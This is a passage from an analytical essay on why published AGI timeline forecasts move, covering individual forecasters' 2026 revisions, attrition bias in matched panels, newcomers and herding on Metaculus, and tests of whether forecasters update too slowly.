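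The newspapers also mistook the dates on the project's website, which came from Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's opinion. The apparent revision was a composition effect, because it compared one person's earlier number with another person's later one. Kokotajlo's actual revision in 2025 was smaller. He wrote that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 when the scenario came out and were now a little later still.

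The revisions of 2026 went the other way. The project uses two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI such that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is the equivalent for research: the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo's forecasts were:

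| Published | Milestone | Date with an even chance | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Faster measured progress, and a lower requirement |
| 16 August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | New method, with little change in the date |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research |

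His forecast moved slightly earlier between April and August. The August date in the table is later only because it is for a harder milestone.

The April revision reflects both new evidence and a change of criterion. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes at a given success rate. The team switched to a newer version of METR's measure and added three recently tested models. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed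 him.

A plain extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much each change was worth. The time horizon at 80% success stood at about an hour and a half in April 2026. If a year means 2,000 working hours, reaching three years takes about 12 more doublings and reaching one year takes about 10.4. The wait from April 2026 would then be:

| | Three years needed | One year needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 66 months | 57 months |
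| Doubling every 4 months | 48 months | 42 months |

Kokotajlo went from the top left to the bottom right, which shortens the wait by 24 months. The faster doubling time accounts for 16 to 18 of those months and the lower requirement for 6 to 9, depending on which comes first. So roughly a quarter to a third of the revision came from the criterion. (The project's model is more elaborate and gives earlier dates than this, with a change of about a year and a half, so only the proportions are of interest.)

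It is debatable whether lowering the requirement counts as a change of mind. The definition of an Automated Coder stayed the same, and Kokotajlo changed his belief about what it takes to get there after he saw a new model. But he could not have derived the lower requirement from METR's measurements, and another forecaster with the same data could have kept it at three years. The post lists the lower requirement only for Kokotajlo, but Lifland's date moved by a similar amount, which suggests that a revision of this size didn't depend on it.

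By August the team distrusted that part of its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Their new favourite method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over 1 is 0.5. The team estimates how quickly this excess doubles and extrapolates to the level expected of an Automated Coder. Two forecasters changed their method almost completely, yet their dates moved only slightly earlier. In April, when they kept their existing method, their dates had moved by more than a year.

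The November revision is closest to a pure response to evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it likely to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They wrote the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

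Many other people also revised their forecasts after METR's report, the blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. A single report can evidently change the forecasts of a whole circle of people within days. If the same people were active on Metaculus, such a report would make the curve fall steeply even if no new forecasters joined.

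### Who is missing from a matched panel

Every comparison of this kind includes only people who answered twice, and their reasons for doing so may be related to their opinions.

This is most obvious when people choose when to publish their forecasts. A researcher who still believes what they wrote in 2023 has little reason to publish it again, while one whose forecast has changed by five years has something new to report. Suppose that half of 100 forecasters now expect AGI five years sooner than they did before, and the other half haven't changed their forecasts. If 80% of those who changed publish a second forecast but only 20% of the others do, we see second forecasts from 40 people who changed and 10 who didn't. The average change among those 50 people is four years, but the average among all 100 is two and a half.

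If people are more likely to publish a forecast when they have changed it, a sample of published forecasts will exaggerate how many people changed their minds. It will distort the direction of change only if people who moved one way are more willing to publish than people who moved the other way. That may have been the case in early 2026, since a forecaster who suddenly expects AGI within two years has a strong motive to warn people. FutureSearch found that everyone who updated moved earlier, but that finding leaves out people who had no update to publish.

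LEAP avoids most of this because the institute asks everybody, but it still loses people. The panel began with 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so if all of them answered the first wave, 135 people, or a third, are missing from the matched group of 264. Those 264 raised their expected level by about 0.24 on average. For the original panel's average to have stayed the same, the missing third would have had to lower theirs by nearly half a level on average. That is possible, but it would mean that the people who left reacted to the same nine months of news in the opposite way from the people who stayed.

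How dropouts affect the results depends on why they left. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan review of attrition in long-running studies, separates participants whom researchers can't locate from those who don't respond despite having valid contact details on file. An expert who has changed jobs and email address probably holds much the same views on AI as one who hasn't. But an expert who ignores the invitation may be bored with the subject, too busy working on it, or tired of the questions, and any of these could be related to their views on AI.

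Taking part can also change people's forecasts. Anyone who has answered eight monthly surveys about AI has probably thought about it more than a colleague who never joined. The XPT had an even stronger effect, because participants read and argued with each other's reasoning. Over the four months, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. There were only nine experts, so one or two people could have caused the growth. Part of such movement comes from the tournament itself, and people outside it would not have made the same revisions.

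A matched panel cannot include anyone who had no opinion at the earlier date. Someone who first took AGI seriously after using ChatGPT has no 2021 forecast to compare, although this kind of change is probably the most common among the public.

### Do these results apply to Metaculus?

One person's revision can be as large as the moves in the Metaculus curves. Kokotajlo's forecast date for an Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half between the start of 2026 and April, while the Metaculus median for general AI moved nine months earlier between October 2025 and March 2026. It is therefore not far-fetched that revisions alone explain the Metaculus moves.

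The individuals and the Metaculus medians agreed less consistently on direction. In 2025 the people on FutureSearch's chart mostly moved later, as did both Metaculus medians towards the end of the year. From then until July 2026, the individuals and the general AI median moved earlier, while the weak AGI median kept moving later. FutureSearch's definition emphasises most cognitive labour, so it is closer to general AI than to weak AGI. Forecasters could move earlier on general AI and later on weak AGI without contradiction if they thought the last criteria for weak AGI were taking longer than expected while AI's broader abilities were arriving sooner.

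The size of the LEAP results is harder to apply to Metaculus. The institute selected its panelists for their expertise or their record and surveys them on a schedule, while Metaculus users choose whether and when to forecast. We can't infer from a modest, steady rise among LEAP members over nine months how a volunteer who last visited the page in 2022 would answer now. We have no matched evidence for the April 2022 fall, the clearest candidate for a composition effect, because the XPT finished its forecasts six months later, LEAP began three years later, and FutureSearch combines everything up to 2023.

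Even with the individual records, a matched panel on Metaculus would need care. If an analyst matched everyone who had a standing forecast at both dates, most would show no change, because a forecast stays in place after its owner stops visiting. The analyst would then be counting inactivity as an unchanged opinion. If the analyst instead matched only people who entered a forecast before the earlier date and another between the two dates, the panel would include those who returned because they had changed their minds and those who reaffirmed their forecasts, but it would leave out everyone who still agreed with their old forecast and saw no need to return.

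The first version would understate how much people revised, and the second would probably overstate it. The bias would hardly matter if the two gave similar answers. If they differed, Metaculus could narrow the gap by asking a random sample of the silent forecasters for their current dates.

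## Are newcomers' forecasts noise or information?

People use AGI forecast curves to learn what current forecasters expect and whether forecasters have changed their minds. Turnover only makes it harder to judge whether they have changed their minds. If 1,900 new people replaced everyone on the general AI question tomorrow, the new median would still correctly show what current forecasters expect, even though nobody had revised a forecast.

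Whether it matters who moved the forecast depends on the reader's question. A student deciding whether to start a six-year degree wants the best current estimate of the date, regardless of who moved it. Someone studying how people reacted to GPT-4 needs to know how individual forecasters revised their dates. If people who had followed AI for years moved their dates by a decade after using GPT-4, it must have surprised them. If newcomers moved the curve by the same amount instead, the established forecasters may have seen GPT-4 coming, or may not have been paying attention.

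Between 26 July and 26 October 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI moved almost a year earlier, to 3 September 2027, and its median for general AI moved almost two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. Newcomers could have caused these shifts. Metaculus rounds its forecaster counts, which stood at about 1,800 and 1,900 on both dates, so nearly a hundred people could have joined each question without changing the rounded count, and 57 are enough to hold half the weight in the median.

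### The case for counting them in full

Someone who forecasts for the first time today can use everything published to date, while a forecast last updated in 2021 reflects what the forecaster knew then. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight for this reason. A newcomer may also be an expert, and it would be odd to discount an expert's forecast because they are new to the site.

As Basil Halperin noted about the April 2022 fall, a prediction market's price reflects the latest trades, whether they come from old or new traders.

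Metaculus lacks the market mechanism that corrects for badly informed newcomers, though. In a market, a newcomer who buys at a bad price loses money, and established traders can profit by correcting the price. On Metaculus, a newcomer risks only a score, and an established forecaster who thinks the newcomers are wrong earns almost nothing by coming back to offset their forecasts.

### The case for discounting them

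Newcomers may not be typical. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, argues that people who are already optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, so AI experts' forecasts are probably too early. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares different groups' forecasts to put a rough upper limit on this bias. AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field.

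AGI questions may attract people in the same way. Someone who thinks AGI is 80 years off has little reason to look for a page about when it will arrive. AI Impacts also expects people who volunteer public predictions to be a more selected group than survey respondents, because a much larger share of people take part when asked. Metaculus is probably in between, because forecasting there takes far less effort than writing a book about AI, but nobody invites a random sample.

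A constant selection of this kind would make the published date too early, but it would not move the date. Selection moves the date only when the kind of person who joins changes, and publicity can cause that change. People who join because of the news, as the newcomers of April 2022 probably did, may not have looked for evidence against an early date.

Newcomers to AGI questions also get little feedback. A careless forecaster soon gets a bad score on a question that resolves within months, but AGI questions can stay open much longer. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a question about the time between weak AGI and superintelligence, closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200.

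### How good are new forecasters?

Questions that have resolved provide some evidence. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares 1,846 users of PredictionBook, a hobbyist forecasting site, by the number of forecasts they had made. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The overconfidence figure shows how far towards 50% one would have to pull the forecasts to get the best score:

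| Forecasts made | Users | Average Brier score | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 47.8% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31.2% |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11.2% |
| More than 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 5.6% |

People who forecast once did barely better than someone who answers 50% to everything. Practice doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between them and frequent forecasters. Users who went on to make at least 50 forecasts scored 0.159 on their first ten and 0.153 on the next forty, so they were already good when they started. The weak forecasters were mostly people who forecast a few times and left. When someone joins an AGI question, nobody can tell whether they will stay.

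Even a poor forecaster can improve a crowd's forecast, for example by being wrong in the opposite direction from everyone else. Nikos Bosse, a Metaculus employee with access to individual records, tested this. For each resolved yes-or-no question, he ranked users by their record before the question opened, then scored the recomputed predictions of up to 30 of the best against those of everyone else.

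The best forecasters alone never clearly beat the full community, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. On questions with more than 200, they even lost to the crowd that was left when he took them out. (Only 175 of his 1,033 questions had 200 or more forecasters, so the results for large crowds are less certain.)

Bosse also removed the users with the lowest reputation scores, expecting a slight improvement, but the community prediction got slightly worse. New users start with a reputation of −0.5, just below the average, so he suspected this filter had mostly removed newcomers rather than people with a proven bad record. If so, the newcomers' forecasts contained useful information, although the differences were small.

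His other results are less favourable to newcomers. When he left out one user at a time, he found that the average contribution improved the community prediction but the average user made it slightly worse. This is possible because the most active users make many of the contributions, and theirs are mostly helpful. The discontinued Metaculus Prediction, which used track records, also beat the community prediction in most comparisons, so track records contain information that the published AGI dates don't reflect.

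Larger crowds do seem to forecast more accurately. In *More Is Probably More*, Bosse (writing as nikos, 2023) took questions with at least 150 early forecasters and drew 5,000 random groups of each size from them. Larger groups were more accurate, and each doubling improved accuracy by a roughly similar proportion, though the gain may shrink as groups grow. An earlier analysis he cites compared different questions with each other and estimated a gain of 0.012 Brier points per doubling, with a margin of error that included zero.

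Some of the gain in Bosse's experiment arises because small random groups often miss the newest forecasts, which are usually better since the outcome is closer. Bosse also warns that he drew his groups from people who had already chosen the question. Newcomers who arrive because of a Twitter post may be a different kind of forecaster, so adding them could have a different effect.

### Why AGI may be different

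Bosse's study of group size used only yes-or-no questions and forecasts made within a year of each other. He suspected that the results might be very different for questions with a range of answers, such as when AGI will arrive. Good track records on short-term questions may not carry over to AGI forecasts either, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned theirs mainly on geopolitics and economics.

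Accuracy also seems to vary with time horizon. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that Metaculus's community predictions were well calibrated on yes-or-no questions less than a year from resolution. On longer questions, events happened less often than the community had forecast, though few of these questions had resolved when the post appeared. If the same is true of AGI, the published dates are too early. Established forecasters could be as responsible for this as newcomers.

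A crowd is accurate when its members make different mistakes, which cancel out. Newcomers who joined because of many different news stories would improve an average, but those who joined in the same week because of the same product release are likely to share whatever mistake the release encourages. Such mistakes eventually become clear when questions about elections or inflation resolve, but questions about AGI may not resolve for decades.

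### Do related questions give consistent answers?

If different groups of forecasters would give different dates, the difference might show up when different people answer related questions. Three Metaculus questions allow this comparison: weak AGI, general AI, and casens's question about the months between weak AGI and superintelligence. The post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* subtracted the weak AGI median (April 2026) from the general AI median (January 2031) and got about 57 months. The median for casens's question was under 26 months.

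In a discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, someone found an 11-year gap between the two AGI medians, even though superintelligence was forecast only about ten months after the first AGI. The reply was that people had pointed out this mismatch at least twice before.

| Reading | General AI median minus weak AGI median | Median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence | Source |
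| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When general AI was at 2038 | about 11 years | about 10 months | *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* |
| When general AI was at January 2031 | 57 months | 25.8 months | *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* |
| About the end of October 2025 | 68 months | 32.6 months | casens; Anthony |
| 26 October 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months | Metaculus |

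Under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter called the forecasts inconsistent, and another answered that their criteria differ. A reply argued that the different criteria make the problem worse, because superintelligence should be at least as hard to build as general AI and the wait for it should therefore be at least as long.

The criteria could still explain the mismatch if the third question starts counting from a later milestone than the one that resolves the weak AGI question. The person who calculated the 57-month figure confirmed that the third question used the same definition of strong AI, but was unsure how it defined weak AGI. To explain the whole mismatch, the third question's version of weak AGI would have to arrive 31 months after the weak AGI question's version.

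A better explanation is that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Suppose a forecaster thinks weak AGI is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, and that general AI will take another 1, 2 or 9 years after that, with equal chances whatever the first wait was. Both waits have a median of two years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median time until general AI is ten years. Subtracting the median for weak AGI gives a gap of eight years, while the forecaster's median for the gap is two years, and these forecasts are consistent.

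This works only if the two waits are unrelated. If a short first wait always meant a short second one, the totals would be 2, 4 and 18, and the median total minus the median first wait would equal the median second wait.

The real forecasts are lopsided enough for this to matter. In October 2026, the middle half of the distribution on the third question ran from 8 to 117 months. If a later weak AGI always meant a longer wait afterwards, the two AGI medians should be 28 months apart. If the wait were unrelated to when weak AGI arrived, they should be about 50 months apart, by a rough calculation from the published quartiles. The actual gap of 38 months is between these, so a single consistent group could have produced all three forecasts.

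Probability on dates that had already passed also widens the gap. A quarter of the October 2026 distribution for weak AGI lay before 23 September, over a month before the reading. Removing the past dates would move the weak AGI median later by up to about a year, and the general AI median by less.

The 2025 reading and the 57-month one are harder to explain this way, because the explanation works for them only if the two waits are nearly unrelated. The 11-year gap is even harder to explain. If the answers about superintelligence were as skewed then as they are now, unrelated waits would produce a gap of perhaps three or four years.

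A likely reason for the rest of the gap is that different people answered each question. The third question has only 357 forecasters, so at most about a fifth of the people on the weak AGI question have answered it, and the newest 24 hold half the weight. In a market with enough money at stake, someone would have closed the 11-year gap for a profit.

### Do established forecasters follow the newcomers?

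Forecasters on Metaculus can see the community's median and quartiles while they set their own sliders, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023). The site can hide the community prediction for a while after a question opens, but the AGI questions have been open since 2020. When newcomers shift the community prediction, established forecasters can see the change and move towards it. A matched panel would then count their move as revision.

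Suppose the established forecasters say 2045, the newcomers say 2035, and the curve is a simple weighted mean. If the newcomers hold 30% of the weight, the curve shows 2042, and an established forecaster who returns and moves a third of the way towards the curve enters 2044. If the newcomers hold 87% of the weight, as they may have in April 2022, the curve shows 2036 and the same forecaster enters 2042. Following the newcomers may be sensible if they know something the established forecasters don't, but a composition effect then caused part of the revision we measure.

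Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argued that Metaculus's scoring rewarded people for forecasting on as many questions as possible, even if they just entered the community median. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought someone could reach the top 100 this way within months. When a user asked whether the site's newer scores had the same flaw, Williams of Metaculus agreed that constant copying would earn a high baseline accuracy score and said staff were monitoring it.

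Sempere and Lawsen point out that a user who enters the current median adds weight to it, so the curve responds more slowly to news. They add that people who copy the median rarely return to update. By contrast, an established forecaster who follows the newcomers pushes the median further in the direction it was already moving.

There is good evidence that people follow a displayed consensus in settings other than AGI forecasting. *Crowd control* (2020) found in laboratory experiments that people partly copied the estimates they saw, and gave more weight to estimates further from their own. If AGI forecasters behave the same way, those who disagree most with a new median would move the most.

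The closest real-world test comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied 38,115 forecasts and found that users who looked at other people's estimates relied less on their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users couldn't see each other's estimates, and nearly 57% when they could.

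Users who look at the page may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment. They hid the estimates from randomly chosen users, collected a forecast, then immediately showed the estimates and let the users revise, which left almost no time for news to change anyone's mind. The average first forecast was clearly more accurate than the average revised one for 10 of 13 stocks, and less accurate for two. Estimize then began hiding the consensus from everyone. Metaculus could run the same experiment on the AGI questions by hiding the curve from a random half of returning users and comparing how far each half moves.

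Evidence from forecasting platforms is more mixed. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014) found that traders did not anchor on the current state of the market. Earlier trades did influence later ones, but this didn't make the forecasts less accurate.

The earlier analysis of crowd size on Metaculus that Bosse cites also tested for herding. Users chose the exact median more often than expected by chance. But the middle half of the forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points whether a question had 8 forecasters or 32. The range would have narrowed if most later forecasters had copied the median. The test covered only the early life of yes-or-no questions, so it can't show whether people who return to a question after years follow the median.

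Established forecasters and newcomers could also move together because they consult the same source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether chatbots had this effect on 179 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. The community predictions had moved slightly towards the answers that three language models later gave. After Spiro allowed for the community's movement towards the true outcome, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, so it can't rule out such an effect.

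The three models made very similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If forecasters come to rely on these models for AGI dates, newcomers and established forecasters could shift in the same direction at the same time, even if neither group looks at the curve.

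## Does a steady trend in the curve show that forecasters update too slowly?

Some readers take a long slide in the AGI dates as proof that forecasters are slow, and conclude that the dates still have further to fall. Their argument has four steps:

1. A rational person's forecast already takes account of everything that person knows, so the forecasts they might give later average out to the one they give now.
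2. If an onlooker can predict which way a forecast will move, the forecaster has overlooked something.
3. The AGI curve has moved steadily in one direction, so an onlooker could have predicted its moves.
4. The forecasters are therefore updating too slowly, and a reader should go straight to the date the curve is heading for.

FutureSearch's *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) used much the same reasoning in April 2026. It described a hunch, formed after seeing which way other people had moved, that dates would keep moving earlier, and took that hunch "as evidence that I should update now". The general AI median did move almost two years earlier between March and October 2026. But the same reasoning would have failed at the end of 2025. Most of the people on its chart who changed their dates that year had moved later, yet everyone who published a new forecast in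 the next few months moved earlier.

### What the rule allows

The first step is correct. If p_t is the probability that a person gives to an event today, then

E[p_{t+1} | what the person knows today] = p_t

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate it with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads is 25%. After the first toss it becomes either 50% or 0%, and these average to 25%.

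The second step doesn't follow, because the rule limits only the average change. The most likely change can still have a predictable direction. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that this is normal whenever the forecaster expects to learn more and the current forecast isn't 50%. In one of his examples, Macron was a 60% favourite in January to win the 2022 French presidential election. A forecaster at 60% who expects to learn the winner has a 60% chance of ending at 100% and a 40% chance of ending at 0%. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the rise would be 40 points and the fall 60, so the average change is zero.

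The same can happen with AGI dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks that in any year there is a 90% chance of steady progress, which would move their expected date one year earlier, and a 10% chance that progress stalls, which would move it nine years later. The average change is zero, as the rule requires. Yet there is a 59% chance that the date moves earlier five years in a row, even though the forecaster is not updating too slowly.

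Augenblick and Rabin prove more generally that, for any sequence of expected values, some process of evidence would make a rational person very likely to produce it. To judge whether the moves are too large or too one-sided, an onlooker needs to know how big a surprise the forecaster thought possible.

The published AGI date is also a median, and the rule applies to the mean date and to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, not to medians. A rational person's median will usually move gradually later as time passes without AGI.

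### A trend without any updating

The argument also treats the curve as if it were one person's forecast. Suppose ten people have forecast 2050 and never revise, and two newcomers join each year and forecast 2035. The mean falls every year:

| Years passed | Newcomers so far | Mean with equal weights | Mean with Metaculus's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2050 | 2050 |
| 1 | 2 | 2047.5 | 2044.9 |
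| 2 | 4 | 2045.7 | 2041.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 2044.4 | 2039.9 |

None of these forecasters has updated, but an onlooker who noticed the pattern could correctly predict another fall next year. The forecasters haven't broken the rule, because it applies to one person's successive forecasts and each of them has made only one. Giving recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does, nearly doubles the fall over three years.

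The trend can't show who is right, so whether a reader should move ahead of the curve depends on whom they trust. A reader who thinks the newcomers are better informed should adopt 2035 at once, without waiting for the mean to get there, while one who trusts the original ten should stay at 2050.

Forecasters can also update too slowly without producing a trend. If new evidence justified moving forecasts ten years earlier, the original ten forecasters might move theirs by only one year, to a mean of 2049. If that year's two newcomers said 2055, the overall mean would still be 2050.

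A steady trend can also appear when no one joins the group or updates too slowly. Suppose ten people forecast AGI in 2050, and each month a different one reads the same important paper and immediately changes their forecast to 2035. The mean falls by a year and a half every month for ten months. Each person updates fully on the day they read the paper, and the trend comes from their reading it at different times.

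### The straight lines of 2023

In spring 2023, readers of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* tried to work out where the general AI curve was heading. One commenter posted a plot of the median against the date of each reading, with a straight line through the points. The line fell by 5.5 predicted years per calendar year. It met the calendar, meaning that the predicted date equalled the current date, on 9 October 2025. (The first version of the plot had a slope of 6.5 years and met the calendar about four months earlier. Downloading the Metaculus data again changed both figures.)

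The curve had risen through 2021 before it dropped, so the commenter refitted the line to the data from 2022 onwards. The new line fell by 16 years per year and implied that AGI would arrive on Halloween 2023. One person replied that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance. Another reader saw one steep update in early 2022, followed by a flat or slowly falling curve with a lot of noise.

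That reader was closest. At the end of October 2025, three weeks after the first line's forecast date had caught up with the actual date, the median was June 2033. In the readings since spring 2023, the median has stayed between April 2030 and June 2033. By October 2026 it was about a year earlier than in spring 2023, whereas at 5.5 years per year it would have moved about 19 years earlier.

The first line didn't match the curve when people discussed it in late March 2023. Traced back from the date when its forecast equaled the current date, the line was near 2040, while the actual median was about 2033. A line with the same slope drawn from the actual median would have forecast AGI for the current date in October 2024.

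The steeper line did pass through the latest readings, but it assumed that the fall could continue at that speed. The ten-person example shows why it can't when newcomers are the cause. If the ten made their forecasts in 2022 and the mean falls by 2.5 years in the first year, a straight line at that rate implies that the mean forecast date will equal the current date in 2030. But nobody in the group, old or new, ever forecast a date before 2035, so the mean can never go below 2035. A fall caused by turnover slows as newcomers make up more of the group.

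A fall that comes from forecasters revising their views also has to slow down. In spring 2023 the general AI median was eight to ten years away, so it could not fall 16 years over the following year. For the fall to continue at the same pace, forecasters would also have to keep receiving news as surprising as that of 2022, and a rational forecaster who expected such news would already have revised their forecast.

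### Was the drop of 2022 foreseeable?

People had argued about predictable updating a year earlier, when the weak AGI median was falling. On 18 April 2022, after a drop of about five years, Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that the evidence behind it hadn't changed his own view. He said he was watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus forecasters would give a saner answer if asked to predict the Metaculus forecast three years later. He commented again on 12 May, after Gato, a DeepMind system that could handle language tasks and games, set off another drop of similar size.

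Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky had never published a distribution for the question. Jotto999 argued that without enough recorded, unambiguous, numerical forecasts to rule out luck, nobody could check whether he had really predicted the drop. Yudkowsky replied that his April comment had implied another update within three years, and that it came within a month. Eli Tyre answered that if no update had come, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question.

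Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky on the substance. He thought Metaculus should have moved before Gato, which only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, explained that he hadn't moved earlier because he doubted anyone would bother to build a single system that did both language tasks and games, as the question required. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved from 2034 to 2026. He had learned something about which systems researchers would build, and could have made this revision without changing his view of how fast AI was advancing. His account is also direct evidence that at least one established forecaster revised by eight years that spring.

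Another commenter, artifex, argued that Yudkowsky's prediction was too easy to deserve credit. The general AI median was so volatile that artifex gave an 80% chance to a five-year fall at some point in the next three years and an 85% chance to a five-year rise. Both happened within months, as the median jumped seven years that summer and then fell back to March 2038. A forecaster who expects a volatile curve to fall at some point will often be right, but can't use that to choose a better date today.

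The median forecast on the weak AGI question rose by 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021. This contradicts MondSemmel's claim, made in defense of Yudkowsky, that the AI forecasts only got shorter, whereas a rational sequence would sometimes get longer. Anyone who followed the trend in late 2021 would have moved their forecast later just before the median fell.

Metaculus had already tried something like the forecast of a forecast that Yudkowsky wanted. One of its questions asked what date top forecasters would give in July 2022. When that question closed in late April, its median was further from the eventual answer than the weak AGI median was, probably because fewer people had kept their forecasts up to date.

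Nobody in these exchanges asked how many of the people who contributed to the May curve had also contributed to the April one. Kokotajlo's criticism would be fair to anyone who had forecast a date in the 2040s and moved it only after Gato, but it doesn't apply to people who had never forecast on the question before.

### Does one day's change predict the next?

Looking at many questions together avoids the problem of judging one curve. The usual test is whether changes are autocorrelated, meaning that rises tend to follow rises and falls tend to follow falls. If forecasters react too slowly, today's change should predict tomorrow's.

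Simon_M ran this test in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, after Scott Alexander noticed a question about a war on which the community prediction fell almost every day. Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the prediction was more likely to fall the day after a one-point rise, the opposite of what Alexander suspected. Simon_M attributed this to noise, since a random jump tends to reverse, and checked by grouping questions by their number of predictions. Questions with fewer predictions reversed more. Those with the most had slight momentum, with a correlation that Simon_M judged by eye to be about 0.1, so a one-point rise would be followed on average by a further rise of a tenth of a point. Over two days the momentum was gone. Simon_M had little confidence that the result would hold for any particular question.

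This is reassuring for short-term questions but weak evidence about the AGI curves, where trends last for months. Suppose a curve drifts each day by a fifth of its typical random daily change. The correlation between one day's change and the next is only about 0.04. But over 100 days, the drift moves the curve twice as far as the random changes typically would, so a daily test could miss a strong trend.

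Standard versions of the test also give false positives. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated perfectly rational forecasters, the simplest correlation test wrongly classified them as irrational 67% of the time. This happened because the test assumes that the typical size of changes is constant, but changes shrink as a forecast approaches 0% or 100%. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) reports a similar problem with regressions of each change on up to four earlier ones.

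Turnover can make forecasters appear either to overreact or to update too slowly. On a question with few forecasters, a newcomer with an unusual view moves the curve, then loses weight as other people forecast, and the curve drifts back. This looks like an overreaction being corrected. A run of newcomers who agree moves the curve the same way for days, which looks like slow updating. Alexander had suggested this as the cause of the falling question. If people began at 80%, the true probability dropped to 10%, and a few people a day arrived and forecast 10%, the average would fall for weeks.

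The steady trend Alexander asked about can also occur when forecasters update correctly. One commenter gave the example of forecasting whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will land on zero within ten days. A fully rational forecaster would start at about 65% and lower the forecast after each day without a zero, to 61%, then 57%, and so on.

### Do forecasts move too much or too little?

Augenblick and Rabin's own test compares how much a forecast moves with how much the forecaster learns. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that, for a rational person, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. In the coin example, uncertainty falls from 3/16 to zero once both tosses are known. The four possible pairs of tosses produce movements of 5/16, 5/16, 1/16 and 1/16, which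 also average 3/16.

People who underreact to news move too little by this measure, and people who overreact move too much. Augenblick and Rabin followed 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, making an average of 119 forecasts each. The volunteers moved 20% too much, and those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. If AGI forecasters resembled these volunteers, they would overreact to news rather than update too slowly. However, the volunteers' questions resolved much sooner, and the organisers encouraged them to keep updating.

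In March 2023 Vasco Grilo applied the measure to the community predictions on 5,335 Metaculus questions. He used only the second half of each question's life, because he expected early predictions to be less reliable. The last row divides his averages:

| | All questions | AI questions (199) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Average fall in uncertainty | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
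| Movement divided by fall in uncertainty | 1.25 | 1.52 |

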